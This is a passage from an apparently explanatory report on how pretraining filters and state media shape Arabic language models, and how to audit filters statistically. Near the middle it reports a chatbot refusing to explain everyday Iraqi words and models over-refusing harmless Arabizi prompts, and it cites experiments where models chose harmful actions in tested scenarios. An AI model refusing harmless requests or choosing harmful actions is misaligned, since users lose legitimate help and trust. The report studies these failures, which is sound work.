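The difference for elections was small enough to be due to chance, and the results for dissidents were mixed. Dissidents had worse associations in Baidu Baike when measured with the words for stability and chaos, but moderately better ones when measured with a general list of positive and negative words. Yang and Roberts think this is because Baidu Baike has too little text about dissidents for the software to learn clear associations. Although Chinese Wikipedia is much smaller, it had more links to two-thirds of the 18 dissidents they checked. Removing text about a group may therefore leave a model ignorant of the group rather than hostile to it.

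Yang and Roberts then trained programs to sort news headlines into positive and negative, using the same labelled headlines but word embeddings from either Baidu Baike or Wikipedia. With the best type of program, accuracy was 82.8% for Baidu Baike and 81.6% for Wikipedia. Comparing overall accuracy would not have revealed that the Baidu Baike versions rated headlines on freedom and protest more negatively, and those on figures whom the party praises more positively. One headline reported that Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped Hong Kong would become as democratic as Taiwan. A simpler program based on Baidu Baike marked it as negative, but the Wikipedia version and the human readers marked it as positive.

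The two encyclopedias also differ in their writers, sources and readers, and Yang and Roberts say they cannot isolate the effect of censorship. Word embeddings are much simpler than current language models, which can take the rest of the sentence into account.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied newer systems and the text that governments add. They compared the Chinese documents in CulturaX with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. CulturaX also supplied most of the Arabic text for Alyafeai and colleagues' model. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the state news. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so blocking those sites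 would leave most of this material in the dataset.

To test its effect, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B, a model that had seen little Chinese, extra pretraining on one of three collections: scripted news, other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics, or random Chinese web pages. They then gave it standard later training in English. All three collections made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original in almost 80% of comparisons.

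Commercial models showed a pattern that fits this result. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in both languages and found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was about 50%.

Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Models' answers in a country's main language were more favourable to those in power when the country had less press freedom. A more recent test with GPT-5.5 found the same pattern, according to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs*.

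The comparison between countries is correlational, and people who write in a country's language may like its government for reasons other than propaganda. The comparison also includes no Arabic-speaking country, because many countries share the language. State media across the Arab world publish in MSA and often contradict one another, so their combined effect on a model is hard to predict.

Still, a corpus filter could strengthen a government's influence without anyone intending it. Official news is usually edited MSA in neat paragraphs, which quality filters tend to accept. Suppose 20 of 100 documents about a president are official news and 80 are independent reports and dialect posts. If a filter removes 5% of the official news and half of everything else, the official share rises from 20% to 32%. The Chinese experiments suggest that such a shift could affect a model's answers, but nobody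 has measured this effect for Arabic.

### Western defaults in Arabic models

Some Arabic models already show a cultural slant that may come from their training text. Naous, Ryan and colleagues tested 16 language models that handle Arabic in *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023). They collected 250 sentences, based on Arabic tweets, in which only an Arab name, dish or place would make sense. They then removed that word and checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to an Arab or a Western replacement.

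A model that understood the context would almost never prefer the Western option. On average, the models preferred it in roughly 40% to 60% of comparisons, and even models trained only on Arabic did so. Models also suggested alcoholic drinks in Arabic sentences that mentioned Islamic prayer. When asked for stories, they used the word "poor" more often for characters with Arab names.

Naous and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training text. They built a simple word-prediction model from each of six Arabic corpora and gave each model the same test. The model built from Arabic Wikipedia favored Western options most often, largely because many of its articles are about Western subjects. The models built from international news and web pages came second and third, and those built from local news and tweets favored Western options least.

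Developers often treat Wikipedia as the standard for good Arabic. The Fanar team's perplexity filter, for example, used a model trained on Arabic Wikipedia. A filter that favours text like Wikipedia and rejects text like tweets could make a model more Western in outlook, or it might select only for style and leave the mix of subjects much the same. Naous and colleagues did not train models on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same corpus, so they cannot say which is more likely.

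### Syrian records that disappeared from platforms

A developer can correct a filter and restore the documents it removed, but cannot restore posts that a platform deleted before a crawler copied them. Syrians filmed their civil war and uploaded a huge number of videos to YouTube, and in 2017 activists noticed that the company was removing many of them.

VOX-Pol's *Vital Human Rights Evidence in Syria is Disappearing from YouTube* explains that some videos existed nowhere else, because not every activist could afford to store copies. By March 2021, the Syrian Archive, a group that preserves footage of the war, had helped restore more than 650,000 videos, but Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that these were only a fraction of what YouTube had deleted.

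The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Syrian Archive, and Witness, which work on digital rights and human-rights evidence, blame vague rules about extremism for large-scale mistakes. Relying more on software seems to have made the problem worse. In March 2020, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter warned that they might remove acceptable content by mistake because the pandemic had emptied their offices. In June, Taipei Times (2020) reported that digital rights activists were worried the software could mistake human-rights footage, particularly from Syria and Yemen, for terrorist content. According to TRT World, a Turkish broadcaster, YouTube acknowledged that it was removing more content that might not break its rules.

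TRT World also quotes a YouTube spokesperson, who told the news agency AFP that the company quickly restores videos when someone points out a mistake. But someone has to notice the mistake, and the person who uploaded the video may have died, fled or lost access to the account. Human Rights Watch's *Social media platforms remove war crimes evidence* (2020) urges companies and others to create an independent archive, so that investigators can still use material the public can no longer see. Human Rights Watch knew of no company that had given journalists or independent groups access to content it had removed and not reposted. It was also unclear how long the companies kept such content.

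Official records do not fill the gap left by removed material. *‘Envision a new war'* (Global Voices, 2019) reports that the French foreign ministry and a United Nations commission had confirmed 163 chemical attacks in Syria, while the Syrian Archive had documented 212. The official count therefore omits at least 49 of the archive's attacks, and a model whose only training data on the war was official reports would have no information about them.

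Videos of ordinary life are even less likely to survive. The six people who were saving Syrian videos in 2017 concentrated on war crimes and other abuses (Texas Public Radio, 2017), but Syrians had also uploaded videos of social occasions and much else. Few people would search for a deleted wedding video, although it may contain more everyday Syrian speech than footage of an air strike.

These examples are videos, and a model trained only on text would not have learned from the footage. It would have lost the titles, descriptions, comments and any transcripts, along with any articles people would have based on the videos. A lot of Syrian material is still online, and some removed pages may survive in older web crawls. No one has measured how much the deletions reduced the amount of Syrian Arabic in training corpora.

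### Religious text that survives through repetition

People quote the best-known verses of the Quran on so many pages that a filter is unlikely to remove them all. If a filter removes each page with probability *r*, and a text appears on *n* pages, the chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − *r*ⁿ

With a removal rate of 70%, a text that appears on one page has a 30% chance of surviving. A text on ten pages has a 97% chance, and one on 10,000 pages is practically certain to survive. This assumes that each page's removal is independent of the others. If the filter rejects every page that contains a certain word from the text, it removes every copy.

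Repetition therefore protects scripture and famous prayers much better than an Egyptian grandmother's explanation of how her village mourns its dead. It also protects the wording of a text better than examples of how people use it. A model can learn a verse perfectly from 3,000 copies without seeing a Moroccan quote it in a joke or a Syrian quote it at a funeral.

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that very common words can also cause difficulties. They gave language models short texts, asked them to pick out the Arab name, place or dish, and compared the results with how often each term appeared in mC4. The models generally did best with terms that appeared between 1,000 and 100,000 times, and worse with terms that appeared fewer than ten times or, especially in Arabic, more than a million times.

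Many of the most common terms have several meanings. *Maqlūba* is a rice dish, but the word also means "flipped", and a model that recognised the dish in English missed it in Arabic. A model trained on a million devotional uses of *shaheed* would not necessarily learn to recognise its other meanings.

### Facts that reach Arabic from other languages

A model can learn about the Syrian war from English newspapers even if a filter removes Arabic ones. There is good evidence that training a model in one language affects its answers in others. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama on scripted Chinese news, its answers in English changed too. The effect was larger in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

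But knowledge that a model shows in English may not be available in Arabic. In tests by Naous and Xu, Llama 3.3 70B correctly picked out Arab place names 99% of the time in English and 81% of the time in Arabic. For Western places, the figures were almost 100% in English and 96% in Arabic. The model only had to find a name in a text, so the results show that its ability in English did not fully carry over to Arabic, but not how well it could answer questions about the places.

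English text can also carry English assumptions. Meta treated *shaheed* as praise because it relied on the connotations of "martyr". A model that learned the Arabic word mainly through English translations might make the same mistake, even if it could recall every date and place in the war.

Text in other languages cannot replace an Arabic account that nobody translated. International newspapers report the largest attacks, but a shopkeeper's description of a checkpoint, posted in the dialect of Deir ez-Zor, probably has no English version. The same is true of most arguments about bread prices or a local imam. A perplexity filter trained on Modern Standard Arabic is also likely to score these texts badly.

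### Repairs after filtering

A relatively small amount of synthetic text can fill some gaps. Tice and colleagues found that adding about 500 million tokens of synthetic text and other material in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as adding ten times as much synthetic text throughout. After later training, the model with the late addition chose the harmful action in 15.2% of situations, compared with 13.2% for the model given synthetic text throughout. The added text lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four points.

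A developer could do something similar for *shaheed* by generating news reports, obituaries and conversations that use the word in all its senses. This might well correct the model's associations, but it could not restore what a particular witness saw, because the program generating the text would have to invent any testimony it never had. The program might also write unnatural dialect, particularly if its own training data lacked the same kinds of text. Because the developer's instructions would shape how the word is used, the synthetic reports would reflect the developer's view of Syrian or Palestinian speech.

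The evidence on whether later training removes an early slant is mixed. Tice and colleagues gave each model the same training in safety and following instructions. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had received examples of well-behaved AI. Yet the model that had received examples of badly behaved AI ended up better than the unfiltered one, so an early slant does not always last. The later training focused mostly on misuse and toxicity, and training aimed at the tested situations might have done more.

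Longpre and colleagues offer two further reasons for doubt. They trained each model on labelled examples of toxic and acceptable text before testing how well it recognised toxicity, and the models pretrained on heavily filtered text still did worse. They also pretrained models on web text from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then trained them further on material from the right year for each test. Each year of mismatch between the pretraining text and the test still lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points. A mismatch in the later training lowered them by 2.8 points a year, so later training mattered more, but it did not make up for pretraining text from the wrong year.

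These models are small by current standards, and commercial developers now train their models far more after pretraining, which may repair more of the damage. But GPT-5.5, which has had such training, still answers political questions differently depending on the language. If its pretraining text is the cause, even extensive later training did not remove the effect.

Later training also has to address what the model is actually missing. A developer who knows that a model misreads *shaheed* can write examples to correct the error. But if a filter has removed most discussions of mourning in Syrian dialect, the developer may never think to write examples of them, and people checking the model in MSA would probably not notice the gap.

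## Testing a filter before training

It is much cheaper to find such a gap before training, but an overall error rate will probably not reveal it.

### What an overall error rate hides

A hypothetical corpus contains 1,000,000 acceptable Arabic documents, 10,000 of which are funeral sermons. A safety filter wrongly removes 40% of the sermons and 0.6% of the other acceptable documents.

| | Acceptable documents | Wrongly removed | False positive rate | Expected number in a random sample of 1,000 |
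|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Funeral sermons | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% | 10 |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 5,940 | 0.6% | 990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 9,940 | 1.0% | 1,000 |

The overall false positive rate is about 1%, which looks excellent. A test on 1,000 random documents will turn up about ten mistakes and about ten sermons. Even if the tester notices that the filter removed four of the sermons, the true false positive rate for sermons could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

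An auditor can learn more from the removed documents. Sermons are 1% of the acceptable documents but 40% of the wrongly removed ones, so anyone who reads the removed text will soon notice them. But to tell whether the filter removed 4% of all sermons or 40%, the auditor also needs to know how many it kept.

### Separate samples for each kind of text

In stratified sampling, an auditor divides the documents into groups, called strata, and draws a separate sample from each. For Arabic, the strata might combine variety, genre and subject, as in "Levantine forum posts about the war". If every stratum gets a sample of the same size, the auditor learns as much about 10,000 sermons as about a million news reports.

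People who know the variety read the sampled documents and mark the acceptable ones, without seeing what the filter did. The auditor then calculates the share *p* of the *n* acceptable documents that the filter removed. The 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 such samples, is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

If the filter removed 80 of 200 acceptable sermons, its rate of wrongful removal is 40%, give or take 7 percentage points. Reading 800 acceptable sermons would halve that margin.

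This formula fails when the filter makes no mistakes in the sample, because it gives a margin of zero. The "rule of three" covers that case. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* documents is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. An auditor who finds no mistakes in 200 documents can be fairly confident only that the true rate is below 1.5%.

A test of chatbots shows how imprecise estimates from small samples can be. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Mizan*, tested 27 language models on questions in MSA and Iraqi Arabic. One of them, Claude Fable 5, refused to explain everyday Iraqi words such as *hassa* ("now") and *khosh* ("good"), and returned a restriction on harmful cyber content as the reason. It refused six of the 50 questions on Iraqi comprehension, or 12%, but with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be between about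 6% and 24%. It refused none of the 40 multiple-choice questions in MSA, so a test in MSA alone would have missed the problem. By the rule of three, its true refusal rate in MSA could still be as high as 7.5%.

If a developer has already run the filter, the auditor can sample the removed and kept documents in each stratum separately. The false positive rate is then

(*R* × *a*) / (*R* × *a* + *K* × *b*)

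Here *R* and *K* are the numbers of documents removed and kept, and *a* and *b* are the shares of each that readers find acceptable. For example, a filter might remove 4,400 sermons, 90% of them acceptable, and keep 6,100, 98% of them acceptable. It would then have wrongly removed 3,960 of the 9,938 acceptable sermons, or 40%. To get a rate for the whole corpus, the auditor weights each stratum's rate by that stratum's share of all acceptable documents.

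The margins above assume that the documents are independent, but pages from one website often share an author, a layout and a subject. If a sample has *m* pages from each site, and *ρ* is the correlation between the filter's decisions on pages from the same site, the sample is worth only

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent pages. With ten pages per site and a correlation of 0.3, 200 pages are worth about 54. The simplest remedy is to take one page from each site.

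The question that readers answer also matters. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) had two linguistics students read 500 English sentences from the web and say whether they would remove each one. The students could also describe the possible harm of keeping it and of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that pretraining filters had flagged. The researchers chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so this is not the filters' error rate in normal use. But the question made the students consider what would be lost by removing a sentence, which a question about toxicity alone would not do.

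Reading a stratified sample can miss kinds of text that nobody made a stratum for. The *Jais 3* developers found some of their filter's mistakes by reading rejected text source by source. Reading a random sample of everything removed can also reveal mistakes nobody anticipated. If a kind of text makes up at least 1% of the removed pages, a random sample of 300 pages has at least a 95% chance of including an example.

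### Comparing removal rates between groups

Reading pages is slow, so an auditor can first run the filter on millions of them and compare how much it removes from each group. The comparison requires only a group label for each page. It can reveal large differences between groups, but not whether the removed pages were acceptable.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) took the labels in *AboutMe* from website owners' descriptions of themselves. They found 10.3 million sites with an "about" page and used software to extract each owner's interests, occupation and location. They then ran ten English quality and language filters on a different page from each site.

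Filtering rules first written for the language model Gopher removed 42% of pages from jewellery designers' sites and 16% of pages from counsellors' sites. Removal rates differed less by location, at 31% for pages linked to Eastern Asia and 26% for pages linked to Northern Europe. The regional gap was wider for a filter that discarded the pages the language identifier CLD2 scored as least English. It was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe.

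Part of that gap came from subject matter. About 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were about industrial products and equipment, a topic the filters generally scored low. Lucy and colleagues therefore used regression, a statistical method, to compare pages while accounting for differences in topic, length and type of owner. Every language identifier still gave the lowest scores to pages linked to Asia. Some of these pages contained foreign names that the software misidentified as another language, and others did mix languages.

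An auditor could copy this method for Arabic, since many Arabic sites have a page headed *man naḥnu*, "who we are". The auditor should report the raw gap as well as the adjusted one. If a filter removes many Moroccan posts because they are short, adjusting for length could make the gap disappear, but the posts would still be missing from the corpus.

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited a filter for DataComp, a collection of captioned images from the web. The filter used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches its picture, and kept the 30% of pairs with the highest scores. Hong and colleagues compared the share of each group that passed. For example, the filter kept 24.9% of images that software had labelled as showing a woman (608 of 2,444) and 27.6% of those labelled as showing a man (847 of 3,070).

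The ratio of the two rates is 0.90. When *a* of *n*₁ items pass in one group and *b* of *n*₂ in the other, the 95% interval for the ratio is

exp[log(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*b* − 1/*n*₂)]

Here that gives 0.82 to 0.99, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The gap can look smaller when the same counts are used to compare removals. Women's images were 10% less likely to pass but only 4% more likely to be removed, because the filter removed most images of both sexes. An audit should therefore report the two rates next to any ratio.

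Even a modest gap can widen an existing imbalance. A second labelling tool found 42% more images of men than of women before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification".

An auditor who compares many groups will find some differences by chance. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor should expect one false alarm on average, even if the filter treats every group alike. Stranisci and colleagues used a standard correction for this, but their group comparisons included only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. They report that the Shutterstock word list flagged 77% of the sentences mentioning transgender people in that sample, so the figure can't be applied to all such sentences on the web.

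### The same sentence in several forms

Dialect posts and MSA articles differ in subject, length and style, so a gap between their removal rates could have many causes. An auditor can isolate the effect of dialect by giving the filter the same harmless sentence in each variety.

Several collections provide such sentences. According to *The Arabic Generality Score* (2025), the MADAR corpus has 2,000 travel sentences in MSA and the dialects of 25 cities, with 10,000 more for five of the cities. *A Parallel Multi-Dialect Arabic Dependency Treebank* (2026) adds grammatical analysis to 1,000 parallel sentences in MSA and the dialects of Beirut, Cairo, Doha, Rabat and Tunis. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) provides about 3,000 exam questions and answers on school and professional subjects, translated by hand into five dialects.

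The analysis depends on the sentences that the filter treats differently in the two versions. Of 1,000 harmless sentences, a filter might remove ten in both MSA and Moroccan, five only in MSA and 45 only in Moroccan. Its false positive rate is 1.5% in MSA and 5.5% in Moroccan, a gap of 4 points. If dialect made no difference, the 50 sentences removed in only one version should split about evenly, and a split of 45 to five would be extremely unlikely. With *b* sentences removed only in Moroccan and *c* only in MSA, the margin on the gap is

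1.96 × √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*

or about 1.4 points here.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) applied this kind of test to English prompts for image generators. One text filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, compared with 43.8% in Chicano English and 32.4% in African American English. The rate barely changed in Indian English and fell by 7.5 points in Jamaican English. Another filter tended to miss harmful prompts written in dialect. Someone auditing Arabic filters therefore can't assume that a filter will be harsher on every dialect, or that two filters will make the same mistakes.

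Travel sentences contain little religion or politics, so the auditor has to write further sets for those subjects. Three kinds of change would test problems that have already caused trouble in Arabic:

- Add vowel marks to a hadith or remove them.
- Write the same dialect sentence in Arabic script and in Arabizi.
- Change one word in a harmless sentence, such as "We buried the *shahīd* beside his father", to *marḥūm* ("the late").

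A native speaker has to check that every version is still acceptable, because replacing a neighbour's name with a militant leader's could turn an ordinary condolence into praise that the filter is meant to remove.

The rewriting can introduce errors. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) gave five chatbots 730 prompts in MSA, Egyptian, Levantine, Arabizi and text with spelling noise. The models refused between 3.3% (Fanar) and 49.6% (a Llama model) of the harmless prompts in Arabizi. Two people checked 30 of the Arabizi rewrites and found six unnatural and two invalid or changed in meaning, so some of the refusals may have been responses to bad Arabizi.

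*AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026) provides another kind of match. Two language models rewrote 10,500 abusive posts without the abuse, in MSA and in Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian Arabic, while trying to keep each post's target and opinion. One post that called someone a dog and a pig became a complaint about unacceptable behaviour. A filter that removes both versions may be reacting to the subject rather than the insult. Three native speakers checked a sample for abuse and changes of meaning, but nobody rated whether the dialect sounded authentic, so the rewrites are weak evidence about how a filter treats real dialect.

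Matched sentences can show that dialect or a single word caused a removal, but not how many real documents the filter will remove, because an eight-word sentence may score very differently from a long page that contains it.

### Ready-made test suites

A functional test suite is a set of short texts grouped by the skill each one tests. For hate speech, one group might contain threats and another might contain texts that quote an insult to condemn it. Each group gets a separate score, so a developer can see when a filter does well on threats but badly on quotations.

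*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) provides test suites for ten languages. The Arabic suite has 27 groups of test cases and uses Egyptian Arabic. Native speakers with experience of hate-speech research wrote the cases, and three other native speakers reviewed each one. Most cases come from templates with a slot for a group of people, so the same sentence can refer to women or to a religious minority, for example.

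Röttger and colleagues tested a classifier trained on labelled posts in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. It did well on held-out posts in those languages, with macro-F1 scores from 0.73 to 0.85. The table shows some of its results on the Arabic suite.

| Kind of Arabic text | Correct answer | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|---:|
| Threats phrased as what should happen to a group | Hateful | 95.0% |
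| Hate written in Arabizi | Hateful | 60.9% |
| Neutral statements that name a protected group | Acceptable | 44.3% |
| Hateful statements that the writer negates | Acceptable | 17.9% |
| Condemnations that quote hate speech | Acceptable | 10.3% |

The classifier wrongly flagged about nine of every ten posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it. Its training data included no labelled Arabic, so a classifier trained on Arabic would probably do better. But a developer who applies a multilingual filter to a language missing from its labelled data risks the same errors.

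The suite leaves out two of the hardest problems in Arabic, reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs. The original English suite tested both, but Röttger and colleagues dropped them because most of the ten languages lacked direct equivalents. A filter could therefore pass the Arabic suite and still remove the Instagram post about *zamel* or a prayer containing *faraj*. The cases average 8.5 words across the ten languages, so they are also a poor test of how a filter treats long documents.

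A team could fill these gaps with new test cases. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extended the design to Southeast Asian languages with help from local sociologists and linguists, and similar suites could cover Moroccan, Iraqi or Gulf Arabic.

Newer Arabic test sets cover more dialects but include fewer examples of acceptable text. *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) presents 24,051 prompts that native speakers wrote and labeled in Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects. The best classifier trained on them had a macro-F1 score of 0.95 overall but 0.85 on Moroccan Arabic. Only 4,832 of the prompts are safe, and none of those are in the hate speech, bullying or fraud categories. The set therefore can't show whether a filter mistakes harmless Arabic for hate speech.

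A simple classifier based on short strings of words and letters scored 0.93, so vocabulary is enough to separate most safe prompts from unsafe ones. An auditor needs harder cases, in which acceptable and harmful texts use the same words.

*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) provides 8,270 harmful prompts, each in MSA and five dialects. Because every prompt is harmful, the set can show which harmful prompts a filter misses but not which harmless text it wrongly removes. The researchers found that a chatbot's safety in MSA did not predict whether it would be more or less safe in dialect.

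### Unreliable readers, labels and judges

Readers will disagree about some documents, as the annotators in Bazaid and Zubiaga's study did on about a third of the comments. When those annotators saw a comment twice, they gave the same answer 93.4% of the time on average. An auditor can report a false positive rate for the documents that every reader accepts and show the disputed ones separately. That rate will be more reliable but probably too low, because the models in the study made more mistakes on disputed comments.

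Using extra readers only for comments that people are likely to disagree about would save money, but Bazaid and Zubiaga found no model that could reliably identify those comments. Readers may also disagree with the rule itself. The Arab readers in Magdy and colleagues' study wanted to keep many posts that they thought broke Facebook's rules, so auditors should ask readers separately whether a text breaks the developer's rule and whether they would remove it.

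Dialect labels cause a less visible problem, because software usually assigns them. Zaghouani and colleagues point out that software assigned the dialect labels in AraSafe, an Arabic safety dataset of about 12,000 prompts. If only 70% of the pages labelled Moroccan are Moroccan, and a filter wrongly removes 40% of Moroccan pages and 5% of the others, the auditor will measure a rate of 29.5% instead of 40%. The software may also miss the pages with the strongest dialect, which could be the ones the filter wrongly removes most often.

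Bazaid and Zubiaga dealt with the first problem by having three annotators check the dialect of every comment and dropping 739 comments that fewer than two of them recognised as their own dialect. To address the second, an auditor can add pages from sources with a known location, such as a city's forum, regardless of the dialect the software assigns them.

Hong and colleagues found a similar fault in labels based on keywords. They had planned to use the words "black" and "white" to find captions about race, but the captions with those words mostly described clothes. A search for *shaheed* would likewise mix reports of deaths with posts by people with that surname.

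Language models can process far more documents than people can, but a model used to check a filter may make the same mistakes as the filter. Stranisci and colleagues tested three models that companies and researchers use to detect unsafe text. Two of them agreed moderately well with Shutterstock's word list, and more closely than with the other filters in the study. If one of these models were used to check what the list had removed, it could repeat the list's mistakes and approve bad removals. GPT-5.6 Terra has labeled modesty advice as sexism, so it could likewise approve bad removals of religious text.

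Judges can also be less accurate in some forms of Arabic than in others. Zbib and colleagues checked a model that decided whether a chatbot had refused to answer. It was right 87.5% to 95% of the time in MSA, the two dialects and noisy text, but 77.5% in Arabizi. Recognising a refusal is probably easier than deciding whether a sermon glorifies violence. In Zaghouani and colleagues' study, a GPT-5.2 judge and a person agreed 77.7% of the time on whether a response was safe.

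An auditor can still use a judge to extend the work of human readers, provided that people check a random part of it:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all documents + (people's rate − judge's rate on the documents that both read)

Suppose a judge reviews a filter's decisions on 5,000 sermons and concludes that it wrongly removed 5% of them. People read a random 300 of the sermons and put the rate at 20%, while the judge puts it at 6% for the same 300. The judge's rate is 14 percentage points lower than theirs, so the corrected rate for all 5,000 is 5% + 14%, or 19%. The correction for sermons has to be measured on sermons, because the judge may make different mistakes on news or poetry.

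### An audit plan for one filter

This plan tests a hypothetical filter that removes Arabic web pages promoting violence by armed groups. A developer could adapt an existing filter, such as the moderation filter in *FanarGuard* (2025). The limits below are judgements, and another developer could reasonably choose stricter ones.

1. Write down the rule and the limits before anyone sees a result. The rule should say, for instance, that prayers for the dead, news reports that quote militants and sermons that refute them are acceptable. In this plan, the filter may wrongly remove at most 5% of any kind of acceptable text.

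2. Choose ten strata, giving most of them to text that the filter is likely to misjudge: MSA war reporting, sermons and legal rulings, vowelled scripture and hadith, classical poetry and history, posts about politics or mourning in Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi, Gulf and Moroccan Arabic, and Arabizi.

3. Draw pages from the corpus before the filter runs, with no more than one page from any website in a stratum. Two readers who know the variety judge each page separately. They also confirm that it belongs in the stratum. Continue until both have accepted 300 pages in each stratum, and set aside the pages on which they disagree.

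4. Run the filter on the 3,000 accepted pages and count the removals in each stratum.

| Pages removed, out of 300 | What the count suggests | Decision |
|---:|---|---|
| 0–8 | The true rate is very probably below 5% | The stratum passes |
| 9–21 | The true rate could be above or below 5% | Read 300 new pages, and pass the stratum only if the filter removes eight or fewer |
| 22 or more | The true rate is very probably above 5% | Reject the filter |

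5. Run the filter on 500 harmless sentences about religion, politics and death. Each should exist in MSA, the five dialects and Arabizi, and the MSA version should also exist with vowel marks. Reject the filter if it removes any version at least three percentage points more often than plain MSA, which means 15 more of the 500 sentences.

6. Test 300 pages that really do promote violence, from several varieties. Reject the filter if it catches fewer than 255. Without this step, a filter that removed nothing would pass the audit.

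7. Run the filter on the rest of the corpus and read 300 random pages from everything it removes. If a kind of acceptable text appears that none of the strata covers, make it a new stratum and repeat steps 3 and 4 for it.

If funeral sermons had their own stratum of 300 pages, the filter that removed 40% of them would remove about 120 and fail. It might pass if the stratum also included many legal rulings that it handled well. Only 15 of the 300 pages might then be funeral sermons, and removing six of them would not be enough to fail the filter. Readers should therefore still check which pages the filter removed when a stratum passes.

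The second reading in step 4 keeps the plan from rejecting too many good filters. A filter whose true rate is 2% in all ten strata would have a 20% chance of passing every stratum on the first reading alone, and a 79% chance with the second. The second reading also raises the chance of wrongly passing a stratum whose true rate is 5%, from 3.4% to 6.5%.

Most of the cost is reading time. If the readers reject or disagree about a third of the pages, they need 450 pages per stratum, or 4,500 in all. If two readers each spend two minutes on every page, they would take 300 hours in total, which comes to $7,500 at $25 an hour. Second readings, the matched sentences and the harmful pages would add to the cost. Long documents take more than two minutes, and reading only the beginning could miss the passage that made the filter remove the page.

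A developer whose filter fails can correct it and try again, but should test the new version on pages not used to correct it. A filter that passes on the same 3,000 pages might only have learned to keep those pages.

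## Finding the damage in a trained model, and what developers disclose

A developer who skips such an audit can still look for damage after training, as can outsiders with access to the model. But they usually don't have the text that the filter removed, so they have to infer what is missing from how the model behaves.

### Two models that differ only in the filter

The best way to link a filter to a change in a model is to train two small models that differ only in whether their training corpus was filtered. Both have the same design and number of training tokens. If the model trained on the filtered corpus is worse at predicting Syrian condolence messages, either the filter or chance is responsible.

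The developer has to set aside the test texts before the filter runs, or they will be missing the same kinds of writing that the filter removes from the corpus. The developer also has to keep the test texts out of both training sets.

A filter's mistakes and its correct removals can both change what a model learns, so comparing two models doesn't separate their effects. A third model, trained on text from a corrected filter, would help. The Jais 3 developers have the default and corrected settings of their filter, so they could train one small model on each version of the corpus and measure how the default errors would have affected the model.

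Small models are poor at conversation, so it is better to compare the probabilities they give to different words. A test of attitudes might begin "The mother who called her dead son *shahīd* was" and compare "grieving" with "inciting". If *g*₁ and *i*₁ are the probabilities of those two words in the unfiltered model, and *g*₂ and *i*₂ are their probabilities in the filtered one, then

shift = log(*g*₂/*i*₂) − log(*g*₁/*i*₁)

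Suppose the unfiltered model gives "grieving" 6% and "inciting" 2%, and the filtered model gives each 3%. The shift is −1.1, so the odds of "grieving" over "inciting" have fallen to a third of what they were. A tester would average the shift over hundreds of sentences in each variety, and include neutral sentences to check whether the filter has made one of the words rarer everywhere.

Chance also affects training. The Tahakom developers found a standard deviation of 0.35 points. With that much variation and three runs of each model, a gap between models would have to exceed about 0.8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Scores on a few hundred dialect questions would vary more.

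The computing cost is modest. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens needs about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations. A chip that completes 400 trillion operations a second would take about 190 hours. At $2.50 an hour, six such runs cost less than $3,000. Training two models the size of Tice and colleagues' would cost about $80,000. For the small models, paying native speakers to write good questions could easily cost more than the training.

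Small models are a less certain guide to what happens in large ones. A large model can learn a fact from fewer examples, so the few sermons that survive a filter might be enough for it. It may also carry over more knowledge from English. But Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical text had a stronger effect on larger models. Small models may also score near chance on hard questions with or without the filter, which would hide a real loss. Training a pair of models at each of two or three sizes would show whether the gap between them grows or shrinks with size, though the trend might not continue up to a commercial model.

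Nobody has published such a comparison for Arabic religious, political and dialect text. The Tahakom developers came closest by training the same small model on text from successive stages of filtering, but they tested it on general benchmarks.

### Tests for a finished model

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, but they can test it, for example by comparing its scores across subjects with those of similar models. If it matches them on physics but scores 20 points lower on Islamic inheritance law, its training data may have lacked legal and religious texts.

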